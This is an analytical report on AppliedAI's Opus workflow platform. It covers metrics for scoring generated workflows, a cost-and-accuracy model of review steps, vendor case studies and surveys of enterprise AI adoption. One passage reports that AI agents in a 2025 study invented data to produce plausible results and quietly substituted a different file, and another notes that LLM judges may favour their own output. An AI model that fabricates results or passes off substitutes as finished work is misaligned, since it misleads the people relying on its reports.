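BLEU gives similar scores to a workflow with 30 per cent of its steps missing and a complete one with half its steps reworded. The rivals' near-zero BLEU scores in AppliedAI's medical coding test therefore mostly show that their wording differed from the coders'.

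BERTScore, the measure of similarity in meaning that AppliedAI used in the 2025 test, rose when more steps were deleted. The researchers compared the first step with the first, the second with the second, and so on to the end of the shorter list. Deleting more steps left fewer pairs to compare, and these came from the start of the workflow, where the deletions had shifted the steps least.

When GPT-4o was the judge, its scores correctly stayed about the same after rewording and changed sharply when the first steps were removed. But they were almost the same whether 30 or 50 per cent of the steps were missing. Such a judge is useful for detecting missing steps but poor at measuring how many are missing. AppliedAI's judge used a different scale and different criteria, so its scores may be better spread, but AppliedAI hasn't published a similar check. Earlier research cited by Kanda and colleagues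 also found that LLM judges can favour their own output. In the medical coding test, such a bias would have favoured GPT-4o over Opus.

The 2024 coverage ratio is probably the most trustworthy score in AppliedAI's tests, because it resembles Chain F1, which fell steadily as the number of missing steps rose. Even Chain F1 is unreliable for a single workflow. The researchers suggest raising an alert when it drops below 0.75, but a six-step workflow that loses two steps scores 0.8 and triggers no alert. In their data, the alert missed 41.6 per cent of the workflows with 30 per cent of their steps deleted, and went off for 21.5 per cent of the complete workflows with half their steps reworded.

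WorkflowPerturb has its own limits. The median workflow has six steps, and 86 per cent come from two collections, one of how-to guides and one of simulated household tasks. Only 13 have 20 steps or more, so the results may not carry over to a coding workflow with 24. The paper used GPT-4o as its only judge, didn't run the workflows, and didn't include plain cosine similarity, the score on which AppliedAI's gains were largest in 2025.

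None of these scores reflects how important a step is. A plan for the medical coding job that left out only the human review would match 23 of 24 tasks, for a coverage of 0.96. A plan that left out only the reformatting of a date would score the same, even though in regulated work that omission could be trivial and skipping the human review could be illegal.

### Newer tests of general models

All five models that Opus was compared with in the 2024 test are long out of date, and AppliedAI has since rebuilt Opus, so the 38-point lead does not show how Opus now compares with current models. In June 2026, AppliedAI's research page still displayed that result and listed no newer comparison.

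Corti, which sells AI for health care, has made a similar claim against more recent models. It told reporters in 2026 that its medical coding system outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Corti releases agentic model for medical coding, says it outperforms OpenAI, Anthropic*, the system has four agents that find evidence, work through the hierarchy of codes, check the guidelines and settle conflicts. Corti also compared it with coding systems that Oracle and AWS had built on general models, a kind of rival that AppliedAI's test did not include. This is also a vendor's own result. It makes it more plausible that specialised systems still have an advantage in medical coding, but it doesn't show that AppliedAI's Opus has one.

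A better procedure can improve workflow design more than a better model can. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports 2,784 attempts by six general models to build workflows for 29 real IT jobs. When a model wrote the whole workflow at once, between 31.5 and 82.8 per cent of its attempts were structurally valid and displayed correctly, depending on the model. Building the workflow piece by piece raised the range to 74.1 to 97.8 per cent. Mistral Small reached 95.7 per cent at about one cent per workflow. A valid workflow can still do the wrong thing, but these figures suggest that AppliedAI's competitors can do much of this work with cheap general models.

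*Chat2Workflow* (2026), a benchmark for turning plain-language requests into workflows that run, found that current models were still unreliable when they had to follow structural rules or adapt to changed requirements. They remained unreliable even when given an agent framework. AppliedAI can therefore reasonably argue that customers need more than a general model and a prompt.

Other researchers now score finished work instead of plans. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, worked with the automation company Zapier on a test of 657 tasks in finance, sales, human resources and other departments. The models work in 40 simulated applications, and the score is the share of objectives they complete without breaking any rules. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6 per cent. A general model that misses about half its objectives isn't ready to run a bank's back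 office alone, so a product like Opus could be useful if its controls raise the score.

For medical coding, *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments* describes a suitable design. Two surgeons assigned billing codes to orthopaedic notes without seeing the AI's answers. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro then coded each of 33 notes three times, and a code counted only if it appeared in at least two of the three attempts. The researchers measured how many codes were right and how many were invalid or invented. AppliedAI could test Opus against a current general model in the same way, using outpatient records from a hospital whose process isn't in the graph.

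## A mathematical model of when a review step pays

AppliedAI's November 2025 *Opus* paper scores a workflow on how often it succeeds, how much a success is worth and how much a run costs. Unlike the company's 2024 cost formula, this model includes the benefit of the errors a review corrects, so a customer can calculate when the review is worth its cost.

### How the model works

Each task in the model has two probabilities. The first, *p*, is the chance that the task succeeds when everything it receives is correct. The second, *q*, is the chance that it succeeds even though something it receives is wrong. If a task's "parents" are the tasks and inputs that feed directly into it, its overall chance of success is

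*P* = *q* + (*p* − *q*) × (the product of its parents' chances of success)

For most tasks *q* is zero, since a program that builds a support ticket from the wrong request type will build a wrong ticket. For a review, *p* is the chance that it leaves a correct result alone, and *q* is the chance that it repairs a wrong one.

The workflow's expected value, which the researchers call its reward, is

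*R* = sum of (*P* × *g*) − *C*

The sum is over the workflow's outputs, and *g* is the value of each output if it is correct. The cost *C* combines the resources a run uses up, the time along its longest chain of tasks, and its peak demand for resources it uses temporarily, such as memory or staff.

This formula assigns a value of zero to a wrong output, but in regulated work a wrong output often does damage. A customer can correct for that by setting *g* to the difference in value between a right output and a wrong one. If a correct loan decision earns a lender $50 and a wrong one loses $2,000, the lender should set *g* to $2,050 when comparing workflows.

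### The complaint emails

The paper's only worked example is a company that turns complaint emails into support tickets. The researchers assume that 5 per cent of misclassified emails get no answer, after which 30 per cent of customers leave; 80 per cent get a late answer, after which 1 per cent leave; and 15 per cent get a poor answer, after which 5 per cent leave. A misclassified email therefore has a 3.05 per cent chance of losing the customer. If a small customer is worth $30 over their lifetime, a correct ticket is worth about $0.92.

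In Workflow 2, the leaner version, a small LLM classifies the email and a larger one reviews the result. The classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, and the review has *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.7. Of 1,000 emails, the classifier gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The review then corrects 70 of the wrong ones but makes 45 of the right ones wrong, leaving 925 correct.

Workflow 1 extracts the email's subject in a separate step and has three reviews.

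| Step in Workflow 1 | Calculation | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the subject | Assumed | 0.950 |
| Classify the request | 0.9 × 0.950 | 0.855 |
| Review the classification | 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.855 | 0.914 |
| Review the account check | 0.7 + 0.29 × 1 | 0.990 |
| Assemble the ticket | 0.914 × 0.990 | 0.905 |
| Review the ticket | 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.905 | 0.926 |

Workflow 1 is right slightly more often than Workflow 2 (0.9262 against 0.9250), but it costs $0.00252 per email instead of $0.00096. If a correct ticket is worth $0.92, the reward is $0.8495 for Workflow 1 and $0.8500 for Workflow 2, so the researchers prefer Workflow 2.

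They add that reliability would matter more for valuable customers, but don't calculate where the ranking changes. Workflow 1 costs $0.00156 more per email and produces 0.00115 more correct tickets, so it is the better choice once a correct ticket is worth more than about $1.35. That means a customer lifetime value of about $44, not far above the $30 in the example. For the paper's two larger kinds of customer, Workflow 1 is clearly better.

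| Customer | Lifetime value | Value of a correct ticket | Workflow 1's advantage per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $30 | $0.92 | −$0.0005 |
| Medium | $360 | $10.98 | $0.011 |
| Enterprise | $16,000 | $488 | $0.56 |

The result for small customers is also fragile. Workflow 2 extracts and classifies in one step, yet the researchers give that step the same 90 per cent accuracy as Workflow 1's classifier, which only classifies. If doing both jobs at once lowered accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points, Workflow 1 would be the better choice even at $0.92.

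The researchers attribute their result to the model favouring speed over reliability. But at the weight they give to time, Workflow 1's extra 2.3 seconds add only about five billionths of a dollar to its cost. Workflow 1 loses because of the price of its additional LLM calls, one of which is a review of the account check. The researchers assume that check is always correct, so the review has no errors to fix and makes 1 per cent of the results wrong. Without that review, Workflow 1 would be right 92.8 per cent of the time, cost $0.00182 and beat Workflow 2 at $0.92. The example is therefore a better argument against reviewing a step that is always correct than against having several reviews.

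Sending every email straight to the larger model, which does the reviewing, might be better than both designs. The paper doesn't consider this option. At its prices, the small model costs $0.00016 per email and the larger one costs $0.0008, so using only the larger model would be cheaper than using the two in turn. It would be the better choice if the larger model were right about 92.5 per cent of the time.

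### When a review makes things worse

If a fraction *a* of results are correct before a review, the review changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*) × *q* − *a* × (1 − *p*)

The first part is the errors the review repairs, and the second is the correct results it spoils. A more accurate draft has fewer errors to repair and more correct results to spoil. The two parts balance when *a* = *q* ÷ (1 − *p* + *q*), which is 0.933 for the review in Workflow 2. If a classifier were right 95 per cent of the time, this review would lower its accuracy to 93.75 per cent.

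*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit for a model that repeatedly corrects its own answers. Accuracy moves towards the limit with each round but doesn't pass it. The paper's predictions closely matched results over five rounds.

Whether a review pays therefore depends heavily on *p* and *q*, and AppliedAI's researchers assumed values for both. Their conclusion refers to "empirical evaluations", but the only results in the paper come from the complaint example, where the accuracies, customer values and departure rates are all assumptions.

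*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) describes a test in which two models reviewed a third model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 786 of which were already correct. Each reviewer had answered 803 of the questions correctly when working alone. As a reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 wrong answers and made 66 correct ones wrong, while Haiku-4-5 corrected 98 and made 122 wrong. A model's own score is thus a poor guide to how well it will review.

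Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had three models review the same set of solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Of those solutions, 52 were correct. Review by a model from a different family led to 12 repairs and no spoiled answers. When the original model reviewed its own work, it rejected far more solutions, including 18 correct ones, but this led to only nine repairs and spoiled three answers. Review by a third, much weaker model changed no final answers and doubled the computation.

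The table converts some of these counts into *p* and *q*. Its last column applies them to a draft that is 90 per cent correct, like the complaint classifier's.

| Review | *p* | *q* | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow 2's review (assumed) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, multiple choice | 0.92 | 0.43 | 86.8% |
| Haiku-4-5, multiple choice | 0.84 | 0.46 | 80.6% |
| Different model family, mathematics | 1.00 | 0.25 | 92.5% |
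| Same model, mathematics | 0.94 | 0.19 | 86.7% |

Three of the four measured reviewers would make the classifier worse. These comparisons are rough, because sorting complaints is easier than olympiad mathematics and errors in it may be easier to repair. But a *q* of 0.7 looks optimistic for a reviewer with no new information. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how 11 models revised their own answers in three widely used tests, and the highest *q* among the 33 results was 0.59. When one model was prompted to be more critical, it repaired more errors but also spoiled more correct answers. Those models are now old, but *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found that a second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

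A customer can estimate *p* and *q* by running a review on cases with known answers and counting the repairs and the damage, but the sample has to be large. A classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time would make only about 20 errors in 200 cases. If the review repaired 14 of them, the true *q* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Errors that occur together

The model multiplies the chances of success of a task's parents, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Suppose a lender's workflow extracts an applicant's income and employer from the same scan, and one scan in ten is illegible. Each extraction succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so the formula gives an 81 per cent chance that both are right. The true figure is 90 per cent, because both extractions fail on the same scans.

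According to the formula, adding a second review like the first to Workflow 2 would raise its accuracy from 92.5 to 93.1 per cent. This assumes that the second review also repairs 70 per cent of the errors it receives, although these are errors the first review missed or caused. If it repaired only 20 per cent, accuracy would fall to 89.4 per cent.

Using a different company's model for the second review may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had LLMs judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Mixing leading models with smaller open ones made the judgements more independent, but a majority vote of the three leading models was still the most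 accurate on that test.

### Paying a person to review

The reviews in the complaint example are all LLM calls and cost less than a tenth of a cent each. The review in Workflow 2 costs $0.0008, so it pays for itself if a correct ticket is worth more than about three cents.

A person costs far more than the LLM. At $30 an hour, a one-minute review costs $0.50. If that person reviewed as well as the LLM, the gain would again be 2.5 percentage points, so the review would pay only when a correct result was worth more than $20 (0.50 ÷ 0.025). In the complaint example, that means a customer lifetime value of about $656, so human review would be worthwhile for enterprise customers' complaints but not for those of small or medium customers.

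People may review better than the LLM does. A perfect reviewer would correct all 10 errors in every 100 emails and introduce no new ones, which would lower the threshold to $5. That is the lowest possible threshold at this review price while the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) has a similar rule for single fields in a document, such as an invoice total. Review pays when the field's chance of being correct is below

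1 − (error rate after review) − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error)

With a 7.5 per cent error rate after review, a $0.50 review and a $20 loss, the limit is 0.90, which matches the complaint calculation. The rule applies to each field separately, so a company can have people review only the doubtful ones.

The saving can be large. Suppose the classifier is right on 12 of 20 doubtful emails and on 78 of the other 80, which gives the same 90 per cent overall. The table shows what happens if a person with *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.7 reviews each group.

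| Emails | Number | Correct before review | Correct after review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20 | 12 | 17 | $10 |
| Others | 80 | 78 | 75.5 | $40 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 92.5 | $50 |

Reviewing only the doubtful emails leaves 95 tickets correct and costs $10, or $2 for each additional correct ticket. Reviewing the rest costs another $40 and makes the results worse. Opus can already send only some Cases to a person. The paper's appendix extends the model to such workflows by averaging the rewards of their branches.

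The difficulty is knowing which results are doubtful. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. When the models did not state their confidence, a person had to check every result. When they had to cite their sources and state their confidence, the share a person had to check fell to 49 per cent, and errors stayed within a 1 per cent limit in 17 of 20 tested combinations. When the models also checked their own output, the share fell to 44 per cent, but the work took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 combinations. For summaries of real fund documents, the models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct results from incorrect ones.

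### When the law requires a review

Some reviews, such as a clinician's decision on medical necessity in California, have to happen whether or not they pay. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU's delay to its oversight rules for credit scoring is now law but doesn't weaken them.

AppliedAI's model can accommodate such rules because it ranks only workflows that meet the customer's constraints. If a customer makes the required review a constraint, no saving will remove it. If the law required a person to check every $0.92 complaint, the $0.50 review would add about two cents of value, and the company would have to treat the 48-cent loss as a cost of compliance. It could still use the model to decide whether the whole workflow was worth running. In this case it would be, at about 35 cents per email.

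Making the review a constraint is safer than giving it a high value, because *g* normally measures what a correct result is worth to the company. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $10,000 treatment may save money while the patient bears the loss. If the insurer set *g* by its own profit, removing the review that protects the patient could score higher in the model than keeping it. Even in the complaint example, a company that follows the model gives better service to customers who are worth more to it, which may be acceptable for complaints but not for medical decisions.

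The formula can still help a company improve a compulsory review. A reviewer who accepts everything has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so the company pays $0.50 and gains nothing. Starting from *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.7, raising *q* to 0.9 would add 2 percentage points of accuracy. Raising *p* to 0.99 would add 3.6, because nine in ten drafts are correct. Asking reviewers to give a reason before they overturn a result might raise *p*, but it might also lower *q* by making them accept more wrong results, so the company would have to measure both.

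### The four penalties

If two workflows have exactly the same reward, the researchers choose the one with the lower penalty. They give every task four penalties, each from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

- Cohesion penalises a task that mixes several jobs.
- Coupling penalises a task that depends heavily on others.
- Observability penalises records too incomplete or inaccurate to establish what happened.
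- Information hygiene penalises records full of irrelevant, repeated or private information.

The complaint example includes a third workflow to show how this works. Workflow 3 merges Workflow 2's classification and review into one task, which leaves accuracy, cost and reward unchanged. But its records don't show what the classifier answered before the review changed it, so Workflow 2 ranks higher. That is the right ranking for a regulated company, whose auditors may want to know what the reviewer altered.

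The mathematics behind the penalties is less convincing. To simplify a formula, the researchers assume that a task's cohesion and coupling penalties add up to 1, and that its observability and information hygiene penalties do too. A loan log with everything an investigator needs and nothing else should get a penalty of 0 for both observability and hygiene, but the assumption rules this out. It also rules out a penalty of 1 for both when a log omits the reviewer's decision and exposes the applicant's medical history.

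If *x* is one penalty in a pair, the other is 1 − *x*, and with equal weights the combined penalty is

√(½*x*² + ½(1 − *x*)²)

This ranges from 0.5, when *x* is ½, to about 0.71, when *x* is 0 or 1. The paper nevertheless describes a scale from 0 for a perfect workflow to 1 for the worst possible one. With these assumptions, the penalty can reach 0 only if the customer gives no weight to one member of each pair.

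The published results don't fit the formula either, unless the weights were very unequal. The combined penalties for the three workflows are between 0.2500 and 0.2848, below the minimum of 0.5 for equal weights. The square of 0.5 is 0.25, so the researchers probably listed squared values by mistake. They then seem to have squared these again to calculate the overall penalties, which they give as 0.251, 0.255 and 0.271. The corrected penalties would be about 0.501, 0.505 and 0.520. This doesn't change their order, so the choice of Workflow 2 over Workflow 3 stands.

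Dropping the assumption that each pair adds up to 1 would fix the scale, but the penalties would still matter only in an exact tie. A workflow with a reward one hundredth of a cent higher would rank first however poor its records were. A bank or hospital should therefore make a minimum standard for records a constraint, like a legally required review.

In March 2026, an AppliedAI engineer wrote in the company's post *How Do You Measure a Workflow?* that a product feature called "workflow insights" uses the paper's results to evaluate customers' workflows. The post emphasises giving each task a single job and showing only relevant data. It doesn't mention success probabilities or the value of a correct result, so customers may have to work out for themselves whether a review is worthwhile.

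## Customer reports and surveys of company use

AppliedAI's mathematical model uses assumed accuracies. Measurements from companies that run Opus could replace them, but few are public. By early December 2026, AppliedAI's partners had published results for three processes: taking on new suppliers at a chemicals maker, keeping health care providers' records up to date, and handling admissions applications. The reports include the name of the consultancy or outsourcing firm involved, but not the name of the organisation whose work Opus does.

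### Who has reported results

The management consultancy McKinsey (2026) published the chemicals case on 21 May, when it announced a partnership with AppliedAI. McKinsey chooses and redesigns a client's processes, and AppliedAI provides the platform that runs them. Firstsource (2026), an Indian outsourcing company, reported the other two results to India's stock exchanges on 1 June. It says both systems are live with clients.

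McKinsey and Firstsource both gain if AppliedAI does well. McKinsey's announcement discloses "a financial interest linked to the performance of AppliedAI", which could mean shares or fees that rise with sales. Firstsource is a shareholder, having announced a "strategic investment" of undisclosed size in November 2025 (Firstsource, 2025). That investment came shortly before the January round or was an early part of it.

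EY mentions deployments at "multiple UAE banks" and in health care, but gives no names, dates or results. EY also helped AppliedAI raise money, and in July AppliedAI (2026) announced a formal collaboration with EY. Another partner, Inception, belongs to G42, which led AppliedAI's Series A. Inception announced on the day of the January funding round that it would combine its products with Opus, according to Khaleej Times' *Inception, AppliedAI partner to build a unified advanced workflow platform for enterprises* (2026).

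| Date | Reported by | Process | Reported result | Reporter's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AppliedAI | Vendor onboarding at a manufacturer | Two weeks to five minutes | Sells Opus |
| May 2026 | McKinsey | Vendor onboarding at a European chemicals maker | Two weeks to under five minutes of "active processing"; over 99% less manual effort | Financial interest in AppliedAI |
| June 2026 | Firstsource | Health care providers' records | 15 minutes to under one | Shareholder |
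| June 2026 | Firstsource | Admissions applications | Eight minutes to about two | Shareholder |
| Undated | EY | Work at several UAE banks and in health care | None given | Adviser and partner |

The top two rows probably describe the same deployment. Seven months before McKinsey published its case, AppliedAI was already citing a manufacturer's drop from two weeks to five minutes. The main change in McKinsey's version is the phrase "of active processing".

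### Two weeks and five minutes

The two-week and five-minute figures measure different things. Before buying from a new supplier, a manufacturer must collect and check the supplier's bank details, tax documents and certificates. McKinsey described the old process as slow and manual, with staff repeatedly chasing missing information, so much of the two weeks was spent waiting. The five minutes cover only the time when the software is working, not any days spent waiting for the supplier to reply.

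With invented figures for the missing numbers, the three possible comparisons look like this.

| Comparison | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time with elapsed time | 14 days | 5 days | 2.8 times |
| Active work with active work | 3 hours | 5 minutes | 36 times |
| Elapsed time with active work | 14 days | 5 minutes | 4,032 times |

The last row shows McKinsey's comparison. Opus can't make the supplier reply, but it may well have shortened the waiting too, since software can request a missing document within seconds, while a busy clerk might take two days.

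The figure for manual effort is more useful because it compares like with like. If staff used to spend three hours on each supplier, a 99 per cent reduction would leave an average of 1.8 minutes. That average depends heavily on how many suppliers still need a person's attention. If one in 20 needed half an hour and the rest needed none, the average would be 1.5 minutes and the claim would hold. If one in ten needed half an hour, the average would be three minutes and the reduction 98.3 per cent. McKinsey doesn't say how often a person had to step in, or whether the 99 per cent includes those cases. It also reports better data accuracy without giving an error rate.

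A fair study would measure the time from the first request to a supplier until the company could place an order, under both the old process and the new one. It would record how many suppliers went through each process, how complicated they were, how many needed a person to step in and how many gave up. Someone who didn't know which process had produced each record would check a sample for errors. The company would need about 1,100 suppliers in each group to distinguish reliably between error rates of 4 and 2 per cent.

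The study would also have to separate the effect of Opus from that of McKinsey's redesign. Dropping a needless approval can save days without any AI, so the best study would randomly assign suppliers to the old process, the redesigned process run by people, or the redesigned process run by Opus.

Finally, it would include the full cost. Suppose the three hours of staff time cost $120, while Opus and its human reviewers cost $19 per supplier. The company saves $101 per supplier, but if the consultants and the integration cost $600,000, it breaks even only after about 5,900 suppliers. That would take about seven months at 10,000 suppliers a year, and almost six years at 1,000.

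### An outsourcer's figures

Firstsource's results are easier to interpret because they give times in minutes both before and after. A health insurer has to keep track of thousands of doctors' licences, contact details and network memberships, which arrive in dozens of formats. The time to process one record fell from about 15 minutes to under one, a reduction of up to 93 per cent. The figure at the top of the same press release is "over 95%", which would mean less than 45 seconds per record.

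The admissions figures don't match either. Going from eight minutes to two is a fourfold gain, but Firstsource reports a five- to tenfold increase in throughput. It also says manual effort fell by up to 90 per cent, which may explain the difference. A 90 per cent cut would leave 48 seconds of a person's time per application, so each employee could handle ten times as many even if the whole process took two minutes. Firstsource doesn't explain the difference, and "up to" means the typical reduction was smaller. It mentions fewer data entry errors in the health care work but gives no numbers, and it reports no accuracy figure for admissions.

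Even a fourfold gain would be valuable. Firstsource also has a reason to be careful, because it could lose its own contracts if Opus gets clients' records wrong. It has long made money from this kind of manual work, so its decision to give some of that work to Opus is better evidence of demand than a consultancy's endorsement. But Firstsource hasn't committed to one supplier. It announced in a separate release that it has also invested in Lyzr.ai, which sells a platform for building and governing AI agents.

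### Counting pilots

These reports add little support to AppliedAI's claim in January that most Opus pilots had reached production. The chemicals maker, Firstsource's two processes and at least two UAE banks make at least five deployments. Five would be a majority only if there were nine or fewer pilots. Firstsource reports that its projects moved into production in the six months after its investment, so they may still have been pilots in January.

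The share also depends on which pilots are counted. Suppose AppliedAI had started 30, of which 12 were in daily use, eight had failed and ten were still running. The success rate would be 40 per cent if all pilots were counted and 60 per cent, a majority, if only finished ones were. "Production" can also mean that the system handles anything from a tenth of a bank's applications to all of them.

AppliedAI could settle the matter by listing every pilot that began before a certain date, without naming customers, and reporting how many were still in use a year later and what share of each customer's cases they handled. These figures would be especially useful because AppliedAI said in its April announcement, according to TechNode Global, that the vast majority of AI agent pilots in regulated industries fail to reach production.

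### Asia and Europe

That announcement was about AppliedAI's new offices in Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong. Bolurfrushan chose these markets for the depth of their regulation and their concentration of banks, insurers and health care firms, according to EnterpriseAM's *Abu Dhabi-based AppliedAI is expanding into Asia*. He said customers want AppliedAI's people "in the office with you" because the software changes their core processes. Six months earlier, AppliedAI had opened Opus to customers who would build workflows without help. The new offices suggest that large regulated customers still need a lot of help, which makes growth more expensive.

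EnterpriseAM also reports that AppliedAI charges for completed work instead of access to the software. This moves some of the risk from the customer to AppliedAI, which earns nothing from a workflow that never runs. But completed work can still be wrong, for example if Opus approved a loan based on the wrong income. It therefore matters to customers whether the contract provides refunds for errors and who decides what counts as one.

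By June, AppliedAI had made Kuala Lumpur its regional hub. As of December, the company's newsroom lists no announcement of a customer in any of the three Asian markets. AppliedAI has also appointed Xenia Schmahl as head for Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In a November interview, she argued that AI benefits companies when they redesign a process as well as automate it.

### Surveys and the institutional bottleneck

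Schmahl's argument is a version of the premise, shared by AppliedAI and its investors, that models are now good enough and institutions are holding AI back. In its partnership announcement, McKinsey made the same argument in similar words, citing its own research that 62 per cent of organisations were experimenting with AI agents but only 23 per cent had scaled one.

Those figures come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025). The survey had 1,993 participants in June and July 2025, according to McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*. The 62 per cent who had at least begun to experiment with agents include the 23 per cent who were scaling them somewhere in the organisation but had not necessarily finished. The gap between the two figures shows that many companies had not got past trials, but it doesn't show why. A company may stop because its managers can't agree on a new process,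 or because the agent keeps making mistakes.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Over the previous year, the share of organisations scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent among those with revenue of at least $1 billion, but stayed at about 22 per cent among smaller ones. The share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI was also unchanged, at 37 per cent, although 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive.

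Models improved greatly during that year. If they had been the main constraint, more companies should have reported a profit from AI, so the unchanged 37 per cent is some of the best survey evidence for the investors' premise. The measure is still crude, because a company whose gains tripled would give the same answer both times. Profits may also lag behind new technology by more than a year. Respondents estimated the effect themselves, and a manager in one department may not know how AI affects the whole company's profit.

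Both surveys also have few respondents from AppliedAI's main markets. The 2026 results on agents by industry include 158 people at financial institutions, 52 in health care and 44 in insurance. With only 44 respondents, the percentages for insurance can be off by 15 points.

McKinsey's respondents aren't typical of business as a whole. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI, while only about a quarter of US businesses do, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's December 2026 article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Most businesses are small, but 36 per cent of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey also weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. The Census figure is a better guide to how many businesses use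 AI, though McKinsey's sample is closer to the large companies that AppliedAI wants as customers.

Companies that sell AI tend to publish better numbers. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 80 per cent of more than 500 technical leaders reported returns from agents. The 80 and the 37 per cent can both be accurate, because a project can produce a return without visibly changing the company's profit, and people who run AI projects may judge them generously.

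### Does redesign pay?

Tinkoff and colleagues call a company a "high performer" if its respondent credits AI with at least 5 per cent of operating profit and describes the value of AI as significant. 92 respondents, about 6 per cent, qualified. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429.

This appears to strongly support what AppliedAI sells, but most companies that redesigned workflows were not high performers. About 69 of the 92 high performers had redesigned workflows, as had about 357 of the 1,429 other companies. About one in six companies that redesigned was therefore a high performer, compared with about one in 50 of those that didn't. Part of the difference may arise because companies already earning money from AI have more reason to reorganise around it. McKinsey, which reports the link, also has a commercial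 interest in it because it sells redesign.

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) covers 51 successful deployments. It can describe what the successful companies did, but without failed deployments for comparison, it can't show which of those practices led to success.

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models. They found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles, and they also reported failures. According to AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026), the interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI, about 19 per cent of which had produced no business value. One law firm's head office had built automations that hardly anyone used. A hotel services director explained that an individual employee has no authority to change how the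 work is done.

The obstacles that came up most often were these:

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to review | 49 |
| Employee resistance | 43 |
| Need for expert review and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

Employee resistance is institutional. Regulation, which is central to AppliedAI's pitch, hardly came up, though it would probably rank higher in a sample of banks and hospitals.

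The two obstacles about review involve both models and institutions, which the investors treat separately. Companies need to check AI's work because models still make mistakes, but they lack the people to do it. A model that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would need far less review, and a company with more reviewers could use the models it has. Opus can send work to the right reviewer and record the decision, but it doesn't increase the hours that reviewer can work.

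Reviewing agents' work is a bottleneck even at a company that makes AI models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic's staff presumably have fewer doubts about AI than a bank's staff do, so reluctance to adopt it doesn't explain the bottleneck.

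### People and agents on the same tasks

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, instead recorded people and AI agents doing the same work. They set 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or designing a company's web page. Three qualified freelancers did each task (48 in total), as did ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different models.

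The agents were at least 88 per cent faster and cost 90 to 96 per cent less, but their work was worse. Some made up data to produce a plausible result. Others couldn't read a file the researchers had provided, so they found a different one. Such errors are dangerous in an office process because the output looks finished. Like the bonus on the December payslip, a figure from the wrong file would pass Opus's type checks.

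The researchers also recorded how the freelancers themselves used AI. Those who used it to help with parts of their usual process worked 24 per cent more efficiently, but those who handed whole tasks to it worked 18 per cent more slowly, mainly because they had to check and fix the results.

Suppose a task takes a person an hour and an agent seven minutes, and checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes. If a person has to redo one task in three from scratch, the average time per task is 47 minutes. If a person has to redo one in two, the average is 57 minutes, a saving of only three minutes. The agent's speed matters much less than how often it is right and how quickly someone can check its work.

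The study is a poor guide to how accurate Opus is today. The agents it tested are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. Its tasks were also separate assignments, whereas Opus processes thousands of similar cases, so a company can learn which errors to expect. But the study does show that model quality was still a constraint in 2025, when the investors were already making their argument, and that AppliedAI's case studies should report error rates alongside their speed figures.

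### When the AI laboratories sell directly

AppliedAI's longer-term risk is that model quality stops being a constraint. The companies that make general models already sell to the kinds of organisation it wants as customers, including in its home market. On 2 November 2026, after Abu Dhabi's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the two sides signed a series of agreements, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Nofal (2026), in CNN Business Arabic's *Chief executive of Inception 42*, reported that OpenAI also signed an agreement that week with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC to use AI in the energy industry. G42, an AppliedAI shareholder, is therefore helping to bring OpenAI's models to ADNOC.

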